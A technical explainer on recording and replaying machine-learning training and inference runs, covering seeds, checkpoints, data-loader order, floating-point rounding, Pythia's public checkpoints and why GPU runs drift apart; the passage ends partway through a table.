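# Recording and replaying AI training and inference to reproduce learned behaviour

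## What it means to record and replay a run

In machine learning, replaying a computation means running it again from its logged inputs so that it takes the same course as before. The computation may be training, which turns a large body of data into a set of numbers called weights, or inference, in which the finished model answers a single question. In both cases, the behaviour people observe came from one particular run. A language model's strange answer, for example, results from a specific sequence of training examples, random choices and arithmetic operations. Developers replay runs to find faults in training, auditors do so to check that a published model came from the published recipe, and researchers do so to change one thing in a run and see what effect it has.

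### Record and replay in ordinary software

The idea of recording and replaying a run comes from debugging. Some software faults are intermittent, so a test might fail once in several hundred runs and then pass every time a programmer watches it. Mozilla built a tool called rr for such cases, which O'Callahan (2014) announced with Mozilla's Firefox browser as the main target. A developer records runs until one fails, then replays the failing run as often as necessary. Memory contents and addresses are the same in every replay.

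rr saves only what it can't recompute, because saving everything the program does would be far too slow. Processors are mostly deterministic, meaning that the same instruction on the same data gives the same result, so the log doesn't need to include the result of an addition. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes the method as drawing a boundary around a computation, logging every input that crosses it and every source of nondeterminism inside it, and then executing the rest again. rr puts the boundary between the program and the operating system. When the program reads a file during recording, rr stores the bytes that the read returns. During replay, rr copies those bytes into the same place in memory without opening the file, and the program continues.

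rr also has to log timing, because an interruption that arrives one instruction later in the replay may send the program down a different path. It uses a processor counter of completed conditional branches (points where a program goes one way or another) to record how far the program had got when the interruption arrived, then delivers the interruption at the same point in the replay. Threads, the parts of a program that run side by side, can race to write to the same memory, so rr runs one thread at a time and logs the switches between them.

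This slows programs only modestly if they do little in parallel. In tests by O'Callahan and colleagues, four workloads took 1.49 to 1.79 times their normal running time to record. A fifth, a software build that normally runs as eight parallel jobs, took 7.85 times its normal running time.

Neural network training is highly parallel, and nearly all the arithmetic happens on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips with thousands of small arithmetic units that work at once. rr disables a program's direct access to the GPU because the GPU can write to shared memory from outside the recorded boundary. Storage is also an obstacle. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Checkpointing and Deterministic Training for Deep Learning* that a general-purpose snapshot of a training program's memory could easily take tens or hundreds of gigabytes. The principle of logging only what the computation cannot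 regenerate still holds, but the boundary has to move, and the natural place for it is around a single training step.

### The training step as a function

A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, the weights. A language model applies such a formula to tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns by predicting the next token in passages of text. Training repeats one step thousands or millions of times:

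1. Take the next batch, a small group of training examples that the model processes together.
2. Compute the model's predictions and the loss, a single number for how wrong they were.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives for each weight the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose a little.
4. Move every weight slightly against its gradient. This is the gradient step; the rule for the move is the optimizer, and the learning rate sets the size of the move.

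Most optimizers also store numbers that they update at each step. A simple one keeps a running total $m$ of past gradients for each weight. At each step it multiplies $m$ by 0.9, adds the new gradient $g$, and subtracts the learning rate times the new $m$ from the weight. Suppose a weight is 1, its gradient is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1. If $m$ was 0, the new total is 0.5 and the weight moves to 0.95. If $m$ was 2, the new total is 2.3 and the weight moves to 0.77. Two runs with the same weights and data can therefore diverge at the next step if their optimizers hold different totals.

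The multiplier determines how long such a trace lasts. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) gives the half-life of a decaying average with multiplier $\beta$ as $\log 0.5 / \log \beta$. That comes to about 7 steps for $\beta = 0.9$ and about 693 steps for $\beta = 0.999$, both common settings.

Training also uses random numbers. Programs usually start from random weights and shuffle the data, and they may switch off random parts of the network during a step. These numbers come from a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that computes a long, random-looking sequence from a starting number called the seed. The same generator with the same seed produces the same sequence.

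Put together, one step is a function. Write $w_t$ for the weights before step $t$, $o_t$ for the optimizer state, $b_t$ for the batch and $r_t$ for the random draws:

$$(w_{t+1},\, o_{t+1}) = F(w_t,\, o_t,\, b_t,\, r_t)$$

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) treats training as the execution of a program. The program's state consists of the weights and the optimizer state, and its inputs are the order of examples, the seeds and the learning rates, which a logged plan supplies.

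The equation implies that two runs agree on $w_1$ and $o_1$ if they agree on $w_0$ and $o_0$, receive the same $b_0$ and $r_0$, and apply the same $F$. The same reasoning applies to step 2 and every later step. A full replay therefore needs the starting state, every later input in its original order, and an identical step function, including how it rounds. A replay can start from any checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state at one step) that holds the whole state.

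The order of training examples can change the final weights even when the arithmetic is exact. Suppose a model has one weight, starting at 0, and is trained once on each of two examples, A and B. A step on A moves the weight halfway towards 1, and a step on B moves it halfway towards 3. Training on A and then B takes the weight to 0.5 and then 1.75, while training on B and then A takes it to 1.5 and then 1.25.

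The whole state includes more than the model's weights. By the definition that Sevetlidis and Pavlidis use, training has memory if the probabilities of the possible next updates still depend on the earlier course of the run even when the current weights and batch are known. This dependence disappears once the state includes everything that carries over between steps: the optimizer's running totals, the position of the data shuffler, the state of the random generator, and in some designs a queue of earlier examples or a slowly moving second copy of the model. A checkpoint that lacks one of these may still load and train without an error, but the run that continues from it will differ from the original.

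Even when all the inputs match, $F$ can vary slightly between runs. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020), a study of image classifiers, notes that models with the same initial weights and the same sequence of batches would be identical if there were no other randomness, but that GPUs add some.

### From scores to an answer

A finished model's answer has the same structure as a training step, although the weights no longer change. The model reads the prompt and computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, a raw score for how well that token would come next. A standard formula turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

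$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature, and a lower temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens. In greedy decoding, the usual meaning of "temperature zero", the program takes the highest-scoring token. In sampling, it uses a random number to pick a token according to the probabilities. The program then appends the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next position.

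Replaying an answer requires the weights, the full prompt, the decoding settings, any random draws, and the same arithmetic. Greedy decoding makes no random draws, but the arithmetic must still match.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a limited number of leading digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. When a result falls between two storable numbers, the computer rounds it to one of them. The 16-bit format bfloat16, widely used for neural networks, keeps only 7 binary digits after the leading 1, so the next number it can store above 1 is $1 + 2^{-7}$, or about 1.0078.

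Now add 0.003 to 1 twice. The exact result of the first addition is 1.003, which lies closer to 1 than to 1.0078, so it rounds back to 1. The second addition does the same and the total is still 1. If the two small numbers come together first, they make 0.006, and 1.006 lies closer to 1.0078:

$$(1 + 0.003) + 0.003 \rightarrow 1 \qquad\qquad 1 + (0.003 + 0.003) \rightarrow 1.0078$$

The same three numbers give two totals. In mathematical terms, floating-point addition is not associative.

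Real kernels usually reduce this effect. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. Many kernels take bfloat16 numbers as input but keep the running total in FP32, a 32-bit format in which the next number above 1 is only about 0.00000012 larger, and round to bfloat16 once at the end. Both orders above then total 1.006, which rounds to 1.0078. But FP32 totals are also rounded, so two orders can give totals that differ in their last digits. If the true sum lies almost exactly halfway between two bfloat16 numbers, those digits decide which way the final rounding goes. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of sums that FP32 does and does not fix. The sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 depends on the order in bfloat16 but not in FP32, while the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 depends on it in both.

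Neural networks are full of sums like these. Programmers call combining many numbers into one a reduction, and every entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a reduction over hundreds or thousands of products. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, a program shuffled and added eight numbers 10,000 times and got 102 different totals, although their true sum is zero.

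A GPU can give exactly the same result on every run, even with thousands of units adding at once. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one bfloat16 matrix multiplication on a GPU a thousand times and got the same bits every time, because the kernel always split the work in the same way. Rounding makes a result depend on the order of addition, so the result changes only when the order changes. In some kernels the order depends on which unit finishes first. In others it depends on the size of the batch, so on a shared server the number of other people's requests can alter the sums used to compute one person's answer.

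Tiny differences between runs can change the words a model produces. Yuan and colleagues report the probabilities at the point where two greedy answers to the same question diverged. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore chose "know" in the first run and "have" in the second, and each answer then continued from different text.

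A fixed seed would not have prevented this difference. Suppose the program samples instead, orders the candidates with "know" first and "have" second, and draws 0.48 in both runs. With the first set of probabilities, "know" covers everything up to 0.4975, so the program picks "know". With the second, "know" covers only up to 0.4664, so the program picks "have".

### Three standards of success

People who say that they have reproduced a run may mean quite different things by it.

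The first possible meaning is that the replay is bitwise identical on the same machine. Every stored number matches in every bit when the same program runs again on the same hardware and software. Engineers call this run-to-run determinism, and it is often attainable. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that a small language model in bfloat16 reproduced its own greedy outputs exactly, even though switching to another 16-bit format changed many of them. "The same machine" can include another chip of the same design. *Stateful Worlds, Stateless Elasticity* (2026), a study of models that generate interactive scenes, found identical bits in all 12 blocks of output compared across separate GPUs of one architecture. It also found that a silent downgrade of a software library could break the match without visibly changing the output. Only a byte comparison caught the difference,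 so a replay that looks right may still fail this standard.

A stricter standard requires the bits to match on any machine. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, reserve "reproducibility" for this property and call the same-machine kind "determinism", since a training run can repeat exactly on one GPU and still give different results on another. Processors differ in how they order sums and when they round, and the same seed produces different random numbers on different makes of chip. Outside auditors need this standard or something close to it because they seldom own the developer's hardware.

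The loosest standard is statistical similarity, where the rerun need only resemble the original on chosen measurements. In many fields that is the sensible test. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), defines reproducibility as a traceable experiment, a measured variance and conclusions that do not depend on one hidden seed, and does not require identical bits. But whether a rerun passes depends on which measurements and tolerance are chosen. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a rebuilt pretraining run for a model with 150 million weights, using the exact starting weights and data order that had been released. The test required results within 1% of the original's on eleven sets of held-out text. The largest gap was 4.7% partway through and 2.0% at the final step, so the run failed, though it would have passed with a tolerance of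 5%.

Similar results are probably enough to support a claim about a training method, and arguably better than a bitwise match, since a method that works only with one exact sequence of roundings isn't very useful. They are weak support for a claim about one behaviour of one model, because two models can have nearly the same average score and still respond differently to the prompt that somebody wants to understand.

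Bitwise identity is especially valuable in a counterfactual replay, where a researcher changes one recorded input to see what follows. If an unchanged replay matches the original in every bit, any difference in the changed one must come from the change. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) uses this design. From each checkpoint, it continues training along two branches with the same seed and batches, and for 200 steps in one branch it triples the weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero. Before measuring anything, it runs an unchanged branch twice from each of three checkpoints and requires the two runs to agree bit for bit. When bitwise agreement isn't possible, *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) recommends replaying with nothing changed to measure how much the results vary, and reporting no effect smaller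 than that variation.

rr's developers intended replay to help programmers understand failures. The project page describes replaying a failing run under a debugger until the programmer completely understands it, and gives an example from Firefox in which a page element has the wrong width, 12,000 units. The programmer sets a watch on that number, runs the recording backwards, and stops at the line of code that wrote it. A neural network's answer usually can't be traced to a single line in this way. A perfect replay returns the same weights, logits and output, but billions of additions each contributed a little to that output. Philosophers of science have long argued over what turns a sequence of causes into an explanation. Replay makes the full sequence available, but it remains an open question what someone who can replay a behaviour knows about it.

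## Recording a training run: seeds, data order and checkpoints

Fixing the random seeds is not enough to make a training run repeatable, although around 2019 developers who wanted repeatability usually did this and expected it to work. *Improving Reproducible Deep Learning Workflows with DeepDIVA* (2019) lists seeds as an obstacle alongside the large number of settings, small code changes between runs, and differences in software and hardware. Researchers also often published too little for anyone to try a rerun. *Towards Training Reproducible Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of 400 AI conference papers in which only 6% provided the code for their experiments. Chen, Wen and colleagues also interviewed 20 developers and scientists at the technology company Huawei, who considered preset seeds the most effective way to control randomness in software. These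 practitioners also managed their code and data carefully, but still could not reproduce their models.

A training program may use several random number generators, and it draws numbers from each in the order its code runs. If a programmer adds a line that draws one extra number from the generator used for the starting weights before those weights are set, every later draw from it shifts by one place, and the same seed gives different starting weights.

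### What the log has to hold

A usable log therefore covers everything that enters the training step, and enough about the program and machines to run the same step again.

| Item | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | Training starts from them, and a seed recreates them only if the same code makes the same draws. |
| State of every random generator | A restart in mid-run has to continue each sequence. Setting the seed again returns the generator to its first number. |
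| Batch order | It determines which examples the model trains on at each step. |
| Data-loader position | It marks how far into that order the run had got. |
| Optimizer state | The next update depends on running totals of past gradients. |
| Learning-rate schedule and position | Most runs raise and lower the learning rate as they go, which changes the size of every update. |
| Code and library versions | A new version may change a default setting, the order of random draws or the method of adding numbers. |
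| Number and layout of devices | They determine how the program splits each batch, and so the order in which it adds the gradients. |

Even a record of exact version numbers can omit details that affect the trained model. Chen and colleagues give the example of Keras, a simplified programming interface for the machine-learning library TensorFlow. A program can load Keras as a separate package or use the copy inside TensorFlow. With version 2.3.0 and later, both options gave repeatable results but produced different models from each other. With some earlier versions, loading Keras separately made training on ordinary processors unrepeatable, even after the researchers had controlled every source of variation they knew of.

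Experiment-tracking tools can do some of this recording. *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (2023), a survey, recommends considering tools such as MLflow, which stores a run's settings, code version and results. Those records help someone start the same program again, but they alone can't restore the state of a run partway through, such as at step 50,000.

### How a data loader changes or loses its place

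The data loader is the part of a training program that reads examples, groups them into batches and passes them to the model. Because reading is slow, loaders often use several worker processes at once. Suppose a loader reads a stream of twelve examples, numbered 0 to 11, in batches of two. In one common design with $k$ workers, each worker takes every $k$-th example and builds its own batches, and the loader collects one batch from each worker in turn. The number of workers then changes the order:

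| Workers | Batches in the order the model receives them |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0,1) (2,3) (4,5) (6,7) (8,9) (10,11) |
| 2 | (0,2) (1,3) (4,6) (5,7) (8,10) (9,11) |
| 3 | (0,3) (1,4) (2,5) (6,9) (7,10) (8,11) |

This example uses no random numbers, so no seed can prevent the change. A developer who raises the number of workers to read data faster on a new machine with more processor cores changes the training run.

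Other loaders decide the whole order centrally and assign complete batches to the workers, so the order stays the same when the number of workers changes. The contents of a batch can still change if the workers alter examples at random, for instance by cropping images, and each worker has its own random number generator. If two workers take turns, the third batch goes to the first worker, but if there are three, it goes to the third worker, whose generator produces different crops.

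Restarts cause a different set of faults. Take ten examples that the loader has shuffled into the order 7, 2, 9, 0, 5, 4, 1, 8, 3, 6, again in batches of two. One epoch, a full pass through the data, lasts five steps. The program saves a checkpoint after step 2, and the machine fails shortly afterwards. What happens next depends on what the checkpoint holds:

- If it has no loader position, the loader begins the order again. In the three steps left in the epoch, the model trains on (7,2), (9,0) and (5,4). It sees four examples twice and never sees 1, 8, 3 or 6.
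- If it has a position that counts batches when workers read them, the count may be too high, because workers read ahead. Suppose they had already prepared batches 3 and 4. The restarted loader goes to batch 5, and the model never trains on 5, 4, 1 or 8.
- If it has the generator's state after the shuffle, and the loader shuffles again on restart, a new order results. Skipping the first four places of the new order will probably repeat some examples and omit others.

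Any of these faults can occur without an error message, and the loss may look normal. A safer design computes the contents of each batch from only the seed and the step number, so the step number also gives the position in the data. The calculation must not depend on the number of devices. Donaghy and colleagues built a data stream for OPEN-1B that is meant to stay the same when the arrangement of machines changes.

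### Measuring a run after it has finished

Recording every quantity that might later be interesting slows training considerably. In *Hindsight Logging for Model Training*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a small image classifier while saving summaries of its weights, gradients and activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes) four times per epoch. The saving added 180% to the training time. Moving it into the background cut this to 26%, which is still a large increase for measurements that people may never look at.

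Their alternative is hindsight logging, which they built into a tool called Flor. The developer logs only the loss and accuracy during training, while Flor saves occasional checkpoints. If something looks wrong afterwards, the developer adds a line to the training script to print the missing measurement, and Flor reruns the script. When the new line doesn't depend on the details of an epoch's training, Flor loads that epoch's saved result instead of recomputing it.

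To save a checkpoint, Flor copies the state out of GPU memory and starts a second process, which converts the copy into a file and writes it to disk while training continues. In the tests, this reduced the average overhead of periodic checkpointing from 4.76% of training time to 1.74%.

Flor also decides how often to save. It writes a checkpoint after an epoch only if

$$\frac{M}{C} < \frac{n}{k+1}\,\min\!\left(\frac{1}{1+c},\ \epsilon\right)$$

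Here $M$ is the time needed to save a checkpoint, $C$ the time needed to compute an epoch, $n$ the number of epochs so far and $k$ the number of checkpoints so far. The developer sets $\epsilon$, the largest acceptable overhead. The term with $c$, the ratio of loading time to saving time, ensures that recording and replaying a run together take less time than training twice. In the tests $c$ was 1.38 and $\epsilon$ was 0.0667, so the overhead limit was the stricter of the two. If an epoch takes 100 seconds and saving a checkpoint takes 25 seconds, the rule allows one checkpoint every four epochs, which adds 6.25% to the training time.

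The rule matters most in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, where epochs may be short and checkpoints very large. Recording added 91% to one fine-tuning job and 28% to another without the rule, but it stayed within the 6.67% limit on all eight test workloads when the rule was used.

Replay speed depends on where the new measurement is taken. For a measurement taken once at the end of each epoch, replay was 7 to 1,123 times faster than retraining. For a measurement inside a training step, such as the gradients, Flor must recompute the steps, but it can divide the epochs among several GPUs, each starting from a different checkpoint. With 200 epochs and 16 GPUs, the busiest GPU has 13 epochs to compute, so replay can be at most 200/13, or about 15, times faster.

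Parallel replay needs checkpoints from which training can resume, but Flor's checkpoints may be incomplete. Garcia, Liu and colleagues discuss a script whose checkpoints contain the model and optimizer but omit the learning-rate scheduler. If a developer loads the checkpoint from the end of epoch 24 and continues, the scheduler starts its schedule over. Flor avoids this by running the script from the beginning. For epochs 0 to 24, it skips the slow inner loop and loads the saved results, but it still executes the other lines, including the one that advances the scheduler. The scheduler is therefore in the right position when Flor begins computing everything at epoch 25.

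After a replay, Flor compares the logged loss and accuracy with the originals and warns the developer if they differ. This check will catch many mistakes, but it is weaker than comparing the weights bit for bit. Each section of a replay starts from recorded weights, so small errors have little time to grow.

A developer may also want a measurement from many past runs whose scripts differ slightly. *Multiversion Hindsight Logging for Continuous Training* (Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2023) extends Flor to provide this, in a system called FlorDB. FlorDB saves the code version after every run. When a developer adds a logging line to the newest script, FlorDB inserts it at the corresponding place in the older scripts and replays them. In the paper's invented example, an engineer learns that the vision system she maintains for self-driving cars has started to miss pedestrians, but she has never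 logged a separate score for them. FlorDB loads the final state of each past version and computes that score, which had fallen from above 0.5 in June to about 0.24 in late August.

FlorDB can replay a run at four depths: only the lines before training, only those after training, the checks at the end of each epoch, or the training steps themselves. Because it timed the original run, it can predict how long a replay will take to within 5%, and the developer can narrow the request before starting. Storage is the larger burden because checkpoints can take hundreds of gigabytes, though the code history usually stays under 5 megabytes. FlorDB can keep as few as two checkpoints per run. The final one is enough to measure the finished model, and one from the middle of the run halves the time for a full replay, since two machines can each replay half.

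The example script in the FlorDB paper saves the model and optimizer but no random-generator state. That is enough to score a finished model on pedestrians. But a replay that reruns the training steps of a shuffled epoch may process the data in a different order from the original, and then it measures gradients that never occurred in the recorded run. Later descriptions such as *Flow with FlorDB* (2024) present the system mainly as a way to query a project's history, for which an approximate replay may often be good enough.

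### Recording the random draws themselves

Chen and colleagues aimed to reproduce the trained model. Practitioners at Huawei had given them two reasons for disliking fixed seeds. Testers wanted runs to vary, because variation exposes faults, but also wanted to be able to repeat a run that exposed one. Developers worried that a fixed seed might lock them into a poor result. Recording the random draws meets both concerns, because the original run stays random but can be replayed.

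Chen and colleagues use a method similar to rr's, but their log covers much less. On Linux, a program gets unpredictable bytes by calling a function named `getrandom` or reading a special file, `/dev/urandom`. Their small library sits between the program and the operating system. During recording, it passes these requests on and saves the bytes that come back, then returns the same bytes during replay. The saved file was only 13 to 38 kilobytes, presumably because programs take a few bytes from the operating system to start their random number generators and compute the rest.

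Random draws cause only part of the variation, so the method also includes checking for GPU operations whose results can change between runs. In LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the researchers found one such operation in the function that adds a constant to each unit's output. They replaced it with a version that always adds in the same order.

To decide whether a model is reproducible, they train it twice under the same setup and compare the two runs. For classifiers, the overall accuracy, the accuracy for each class and every prediction on the test data must be identical. The loss after each epoch and the number of epochs must also match. If anything differs, they examine the program's calls for another source of variation, fix it and train again. They accept differences in running time. They do not compare the weights, so passing the test does not prove that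 the models are bitwise identical, but the test is far stricter than requiring similar average accuracy.

Researchers tested six open-source image classifiers, running each setup 16 times and comparing the runs in eight pairs. All six were reproducible when the researchers replayed recorded random draws and replaced nondeterministic operations with deterministic ones. ModelX, a commercial model that forecasts energy use in a Huawei system serving tens of millions of customers, failed at first because the standard replacements did not cover one summing function. With an experimental replacement for that function, all of its predictions matched.

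The comparison with fixed seeds shows most clearly that seeds alone are not enough to reproduce a training run. The table gives the largest difference that Chen and colleagues found between paired runs that used the same seed but ordinary GPU operations.

| Model | Overall accuracy (percentage points) | Accuracy for one class (percentage points) | Predictions that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
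| ResNet-38 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 209 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.8 | 5.3 | 188 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1.7 | 25.0 | 453 |

Fixing the seed worked perfectly for the three small networks, which may help explain why the belief that it is enough lasted. For ResNet-38, it barely reduced the largest number of differing predictions, from 219 with nothing controlled to 209. Average accuracy does not show most of this disagreement. In WRN-28-10, accuracy for one class changed by 25 points while overall accuracy changed by less than 2.

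The full method made training 24% to 114% slower. Training time for the largest classifier, WRN-28-10, rose from about 7 hours to 15. Nearly all of the slowdown came from the replacement GPU operations, and recording the random draws added no statistically significant time. The models were small by later standards, and each was trained on a single type of GPU.

### Pythia and the public record of a run

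Training language models became so expensive that few outsiders could attempt a full rerun. *Pythia* (2023) made parts of such runs available to everyone. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released 16 language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. It trained eight sizes on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and eight on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Within each group, all sizes received the data in the same order.

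Each model in EleutherAI's Pythia suite comes with 154 checkpoints, covering the untrained model, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. According to the Pythia paper, OPT, an earlier public family of language models, had two checkpoints for at least one of its models, and BLOOM had eight. EleutherAI also released a script that rebuilds the data loader, so researchers can see exactly what any batch contained. The paper describes using this to resume some runs with altered text.

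Checkpoints this close together make a replay cheap. Suppose a researcher wants the state of a Pythia model after step 71,700. The nearest checkpoint is at step 72,000, but training can't run backwards, so the replay has to start from step 71,000:

1. Load the complete training state saved after step 71,000.
2. Use the rebuilt data loader to fetch the batches for steps 71,001 to 71,700.
3. Run those 700 steps with the original learning rates and the same arithmetic.

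A batch contains 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, so the replay processes about 1.5 billion tokens. Starting from the untrained model would take 71,700 steps, about a hundred times as many as the replay. With a checkpoint every $K$ steps, replaying to a chosen step takes at most $K-1$ steps, and about $K/2$ on average. Halving $K$ halves the average replay length and doubles the storage for checkpoints.

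EleutherAI published the weights for direct download, but its documentation said it did not serve the checkpoints with optimizer states at scale, because they were large and it expected little demand. A replay from weights alone departs from the original run at its first update. An unsigned note, *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, reports that EleutherAI's repositories now contain many optimizer files and that the samples examined also held the scheduler position and random-generator state, but that coverage is still inconsistent.

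The public record has also contained mistakes. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that uses the order of training data to identify the run that produced a model. Language models are more likely to repeat text they saw late in training, so the probabilities a finished model assigns to its training passages correlate slightly with the order in which it saw them. The test showed that the 2.8-billion-weight model EleutherAI had labelled as trained on the deduplicated Pile had probably been trained on the standard one. The probability of a correlation that strong arising by chance is about $10^{-60}$.

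*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, an undated personal write-up, describes an attempt to check this by restarting training from the model's published initial weights on both versions of the Pile. No rerun matched the published weights exactly. In the best attempt, the straight-line distance from the published weights was 2.36 after training on the standard Pile and 2.63 after training on the deduplicated one. By contrast, a rerun of a 70-million-weight model whose label was not in doubt came closer on the deduplicated data, consistent with its label. The write-up calls the evidence convincing but not conclusive, which seems fair. An inexact replay can still help decide between two possible training histories if a control run shows that the method can distinguish them.

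The same experiments show why the device layout belongs in the log. The original run used 64 GPUs, so each handled 16 passages per batch. The reruns used 8 or 16 GPUs, so each GPU had to process its share in several pieces and add up the gradients before the update. On the standard Pile, the distance from the published weights was 3.75 with 8 GPUs processing 32 pieces each, 2.72 with 8 GPUs processing 16 each, and 2.36 with 16 GPUs processing 8 each. The write-up attributes these differences to the number of pieces. But the number of GPUs probably matters too, because going from 16 pieces to 8 larger ones on 8 GPUs only reduced the distance from 2.72 to 2.69.

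Some of the uploaded files were wrong as well. In one release of the standard 2.8-billion-weight model, every checkpoint file contained the final weights. According to the unsigned note, the repositories for the standard 14-million- and 31-million-weight models held models that EleutherAI had trained on deduplicated data until February 2026, when this was corrected. A checksum, a short number computed from a file's contents, would reveal many such errors if the developer logged it during the run. Chen and colleagues check their datasets this way before retraining.

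Later open releases include more varied runs and more detail about the data. EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* provides runs of small Pythia models from additional seeds, with training-data information for each. The OLMo models also have ordered training data, and OLMo 2 includes versions that finished training on different shuffles of the same 50 billion tokens. Even exact starting weights and data order may not be enough to reproduce a model, as the failed rebuild of the 150-million-weight model showed.

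The unsigned note proposes testing a public checkpoint by resuming it for one step and checking whether the loss and the resulting state match the original. Pythia's early checkpoints allow a limited version of this test, since the weights after steps 0, 1 and 2 are public. In the 70-million-weight rerun on the deduplicated data, the distance from the published weights was 0.00 to two decimal places after step 2, 0.06 after step 8 and 113.34 after step 1,000.

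## Why two training runs from one seed drift apart

Differences between the machines may account for some of the divergence in the 70-million-weight Pythia rerun. But two runs on the same machine can also diverge, even with the same seeds, data order and starting weights. These fix what enters each training step, but not the order in which the GPU adds numbers within the step. Because of rounding, a different order can change the last bits of the new weights.

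### Where the order of addition changes

Atomic additions are a common cause of differences between runs on one machine. A GPU has many cores (132 in Nvidia's H200), and several often have to add to the same number in memory. In an atomic addition, a core reads the number, adds to it and writes the result back without interruption from other cores. This prevents contributions from getting lost, but their order still depends on small differences in when the cores finish. Because each addition is rounded, a different order can produce a different total.

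This problem arises in attention, the operation that lets a language model use other tokens when it processes a given one. Attention compares a query, computed from one token, with a key from each of the others, and uses the matches to weight a third set of numbers, the values. FlashAttention, a widely used implementation, computes attention in blocks to avoid storing the full table of matches. Its forward pass, which computes the output, is deterministic, but its backward pass, which computes the gradients, is nondeterministic by default.

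*DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains how the backward pass of attention can give different gradients in identical runs. Each core takes a block of keys and values and works through the queries, so the gradient for a key adds up inside one core, in a fixed order. But the gradient for a query needs a contribution from every block of keys, so many cores add to it atomically, and the order can change from run to run. When Qiang and colleagues repeated an identical backward pass ten times, the maximum deviation in the gradients was zero with a fixed order. Without one, it averaged 0.00024 for full attention and 0.00049 for causal attention, in which a token can use only itself and earlier tokens.

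Scatter-add, which adds each number in a list to a chosen slot in memory, can vary between runs for the same reason. For example, a language model has a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary. If the token "the" appears 500 times in a batch, 500 gradients have to be added together for that row. A kernel that adds them atomically can produce a slightly different total each time.

Matrix multiplication varies less often because the order of addition stays the same if one core computes each whole sum. Some kernels split the sum among several blocks to keep more of the GPU busy, and the result can then depend on the order in which the blocks finish. Qiang and colleagues note that large training batches usually provide enough parallel work without splitting, so turning it off slows training only slightly.

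Automatic kernel selection can change the order even when every available kernel is deterministic. Nvidia's cuDNN library can time several algorithms for a convolution, an operation common in image models, and use the fastest for the rest of the program's run. According to *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the documentation for the machine-learning library PyTorch, noise in these timings can change the choice on the next run, even on the same machine. A restart from a checkpoint repeats the timing, so a single training run could switch algorithms partway through. *mlf-core* (2021), which presents a framework for deterministic training, suggests that some of its repeatable runs on several GPUs may have matched because cuDNN happened to select deterministic algorithms. Turning the timing off keeps the choice the same on one machine, but a new GPU or library version may still change it.

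Devices can sum gradients in the same order on every run as long as the arrangement of devices stays the same. Suppose four examples have gradients $g_1$ to $g_4$. One GPU might add them as $((g_1+g_2)+g_3)+g_4$. Two GPUs would each add a pair and then combine the results, giving $(g_1+g_2)+(g_3+g_4)$, which can round differently. The communication library also has several ways to combine results. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the chip maker's Primus training software, fixes this choice to a ring, in which each GPU passes partial sums to its neighbour. Changing the number of GPUs, how they divide the model or the library version can still change the results, according to the guide.

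Sharing a GPU is another possible cause. *Determinism-Preserving GPU Spatial Sharing with Vitamin-E* (2026) warns that a program's output may depend on how much of the chip it receives at a given moment and on what unrelated programs are doing.

### How a last-bit difference grows

A difference in the last bit of a weight would hardly matter if it stayed that small. But the next gradient depends on the weights, so two runs with slightly different weights also compute slightly different updates. For a single weight and a plain gradient step, the difference $\delta$ between two runs changes roughly as follows:

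$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (1-\eta h)\,\delta_t$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $h$ is the curvature of the loss, the rate at which its slope changes. In a gentle valley $h$ is positive, so the factor is below 1 and the difference shrinks. Near the top of a hill $h$ is negative and the difference grows. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $h = -0.5$, it grows by 5% per step, or by a factor of about 130 in 100 steps and about 300 million in 400. After 400 steps, a difference of $5 \times 10^{-10}$ would become 0.15. A very steep valley can also amplify differences, because the factor is below −1 when $\eta h$ exceeds 2.

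Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested how small a change can be and still matter. They trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. They then repeated the run, changing only one weight in the first layer, to the next number that the 32-bit format can store. The two models' test accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after the first epoch, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third. Accuracy changes quickly at that stage, and by the end of training the gap was only 0.12 points, with both models at about 90%.

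The models disagree more over individual pictures than the average shows. Summers and Dinneen measured this disagreement by training 100 models for each source of variation while holding the other sources fixed.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Predictions on which two models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
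| Random changes to the pictures | 0.23 | 10.7% |
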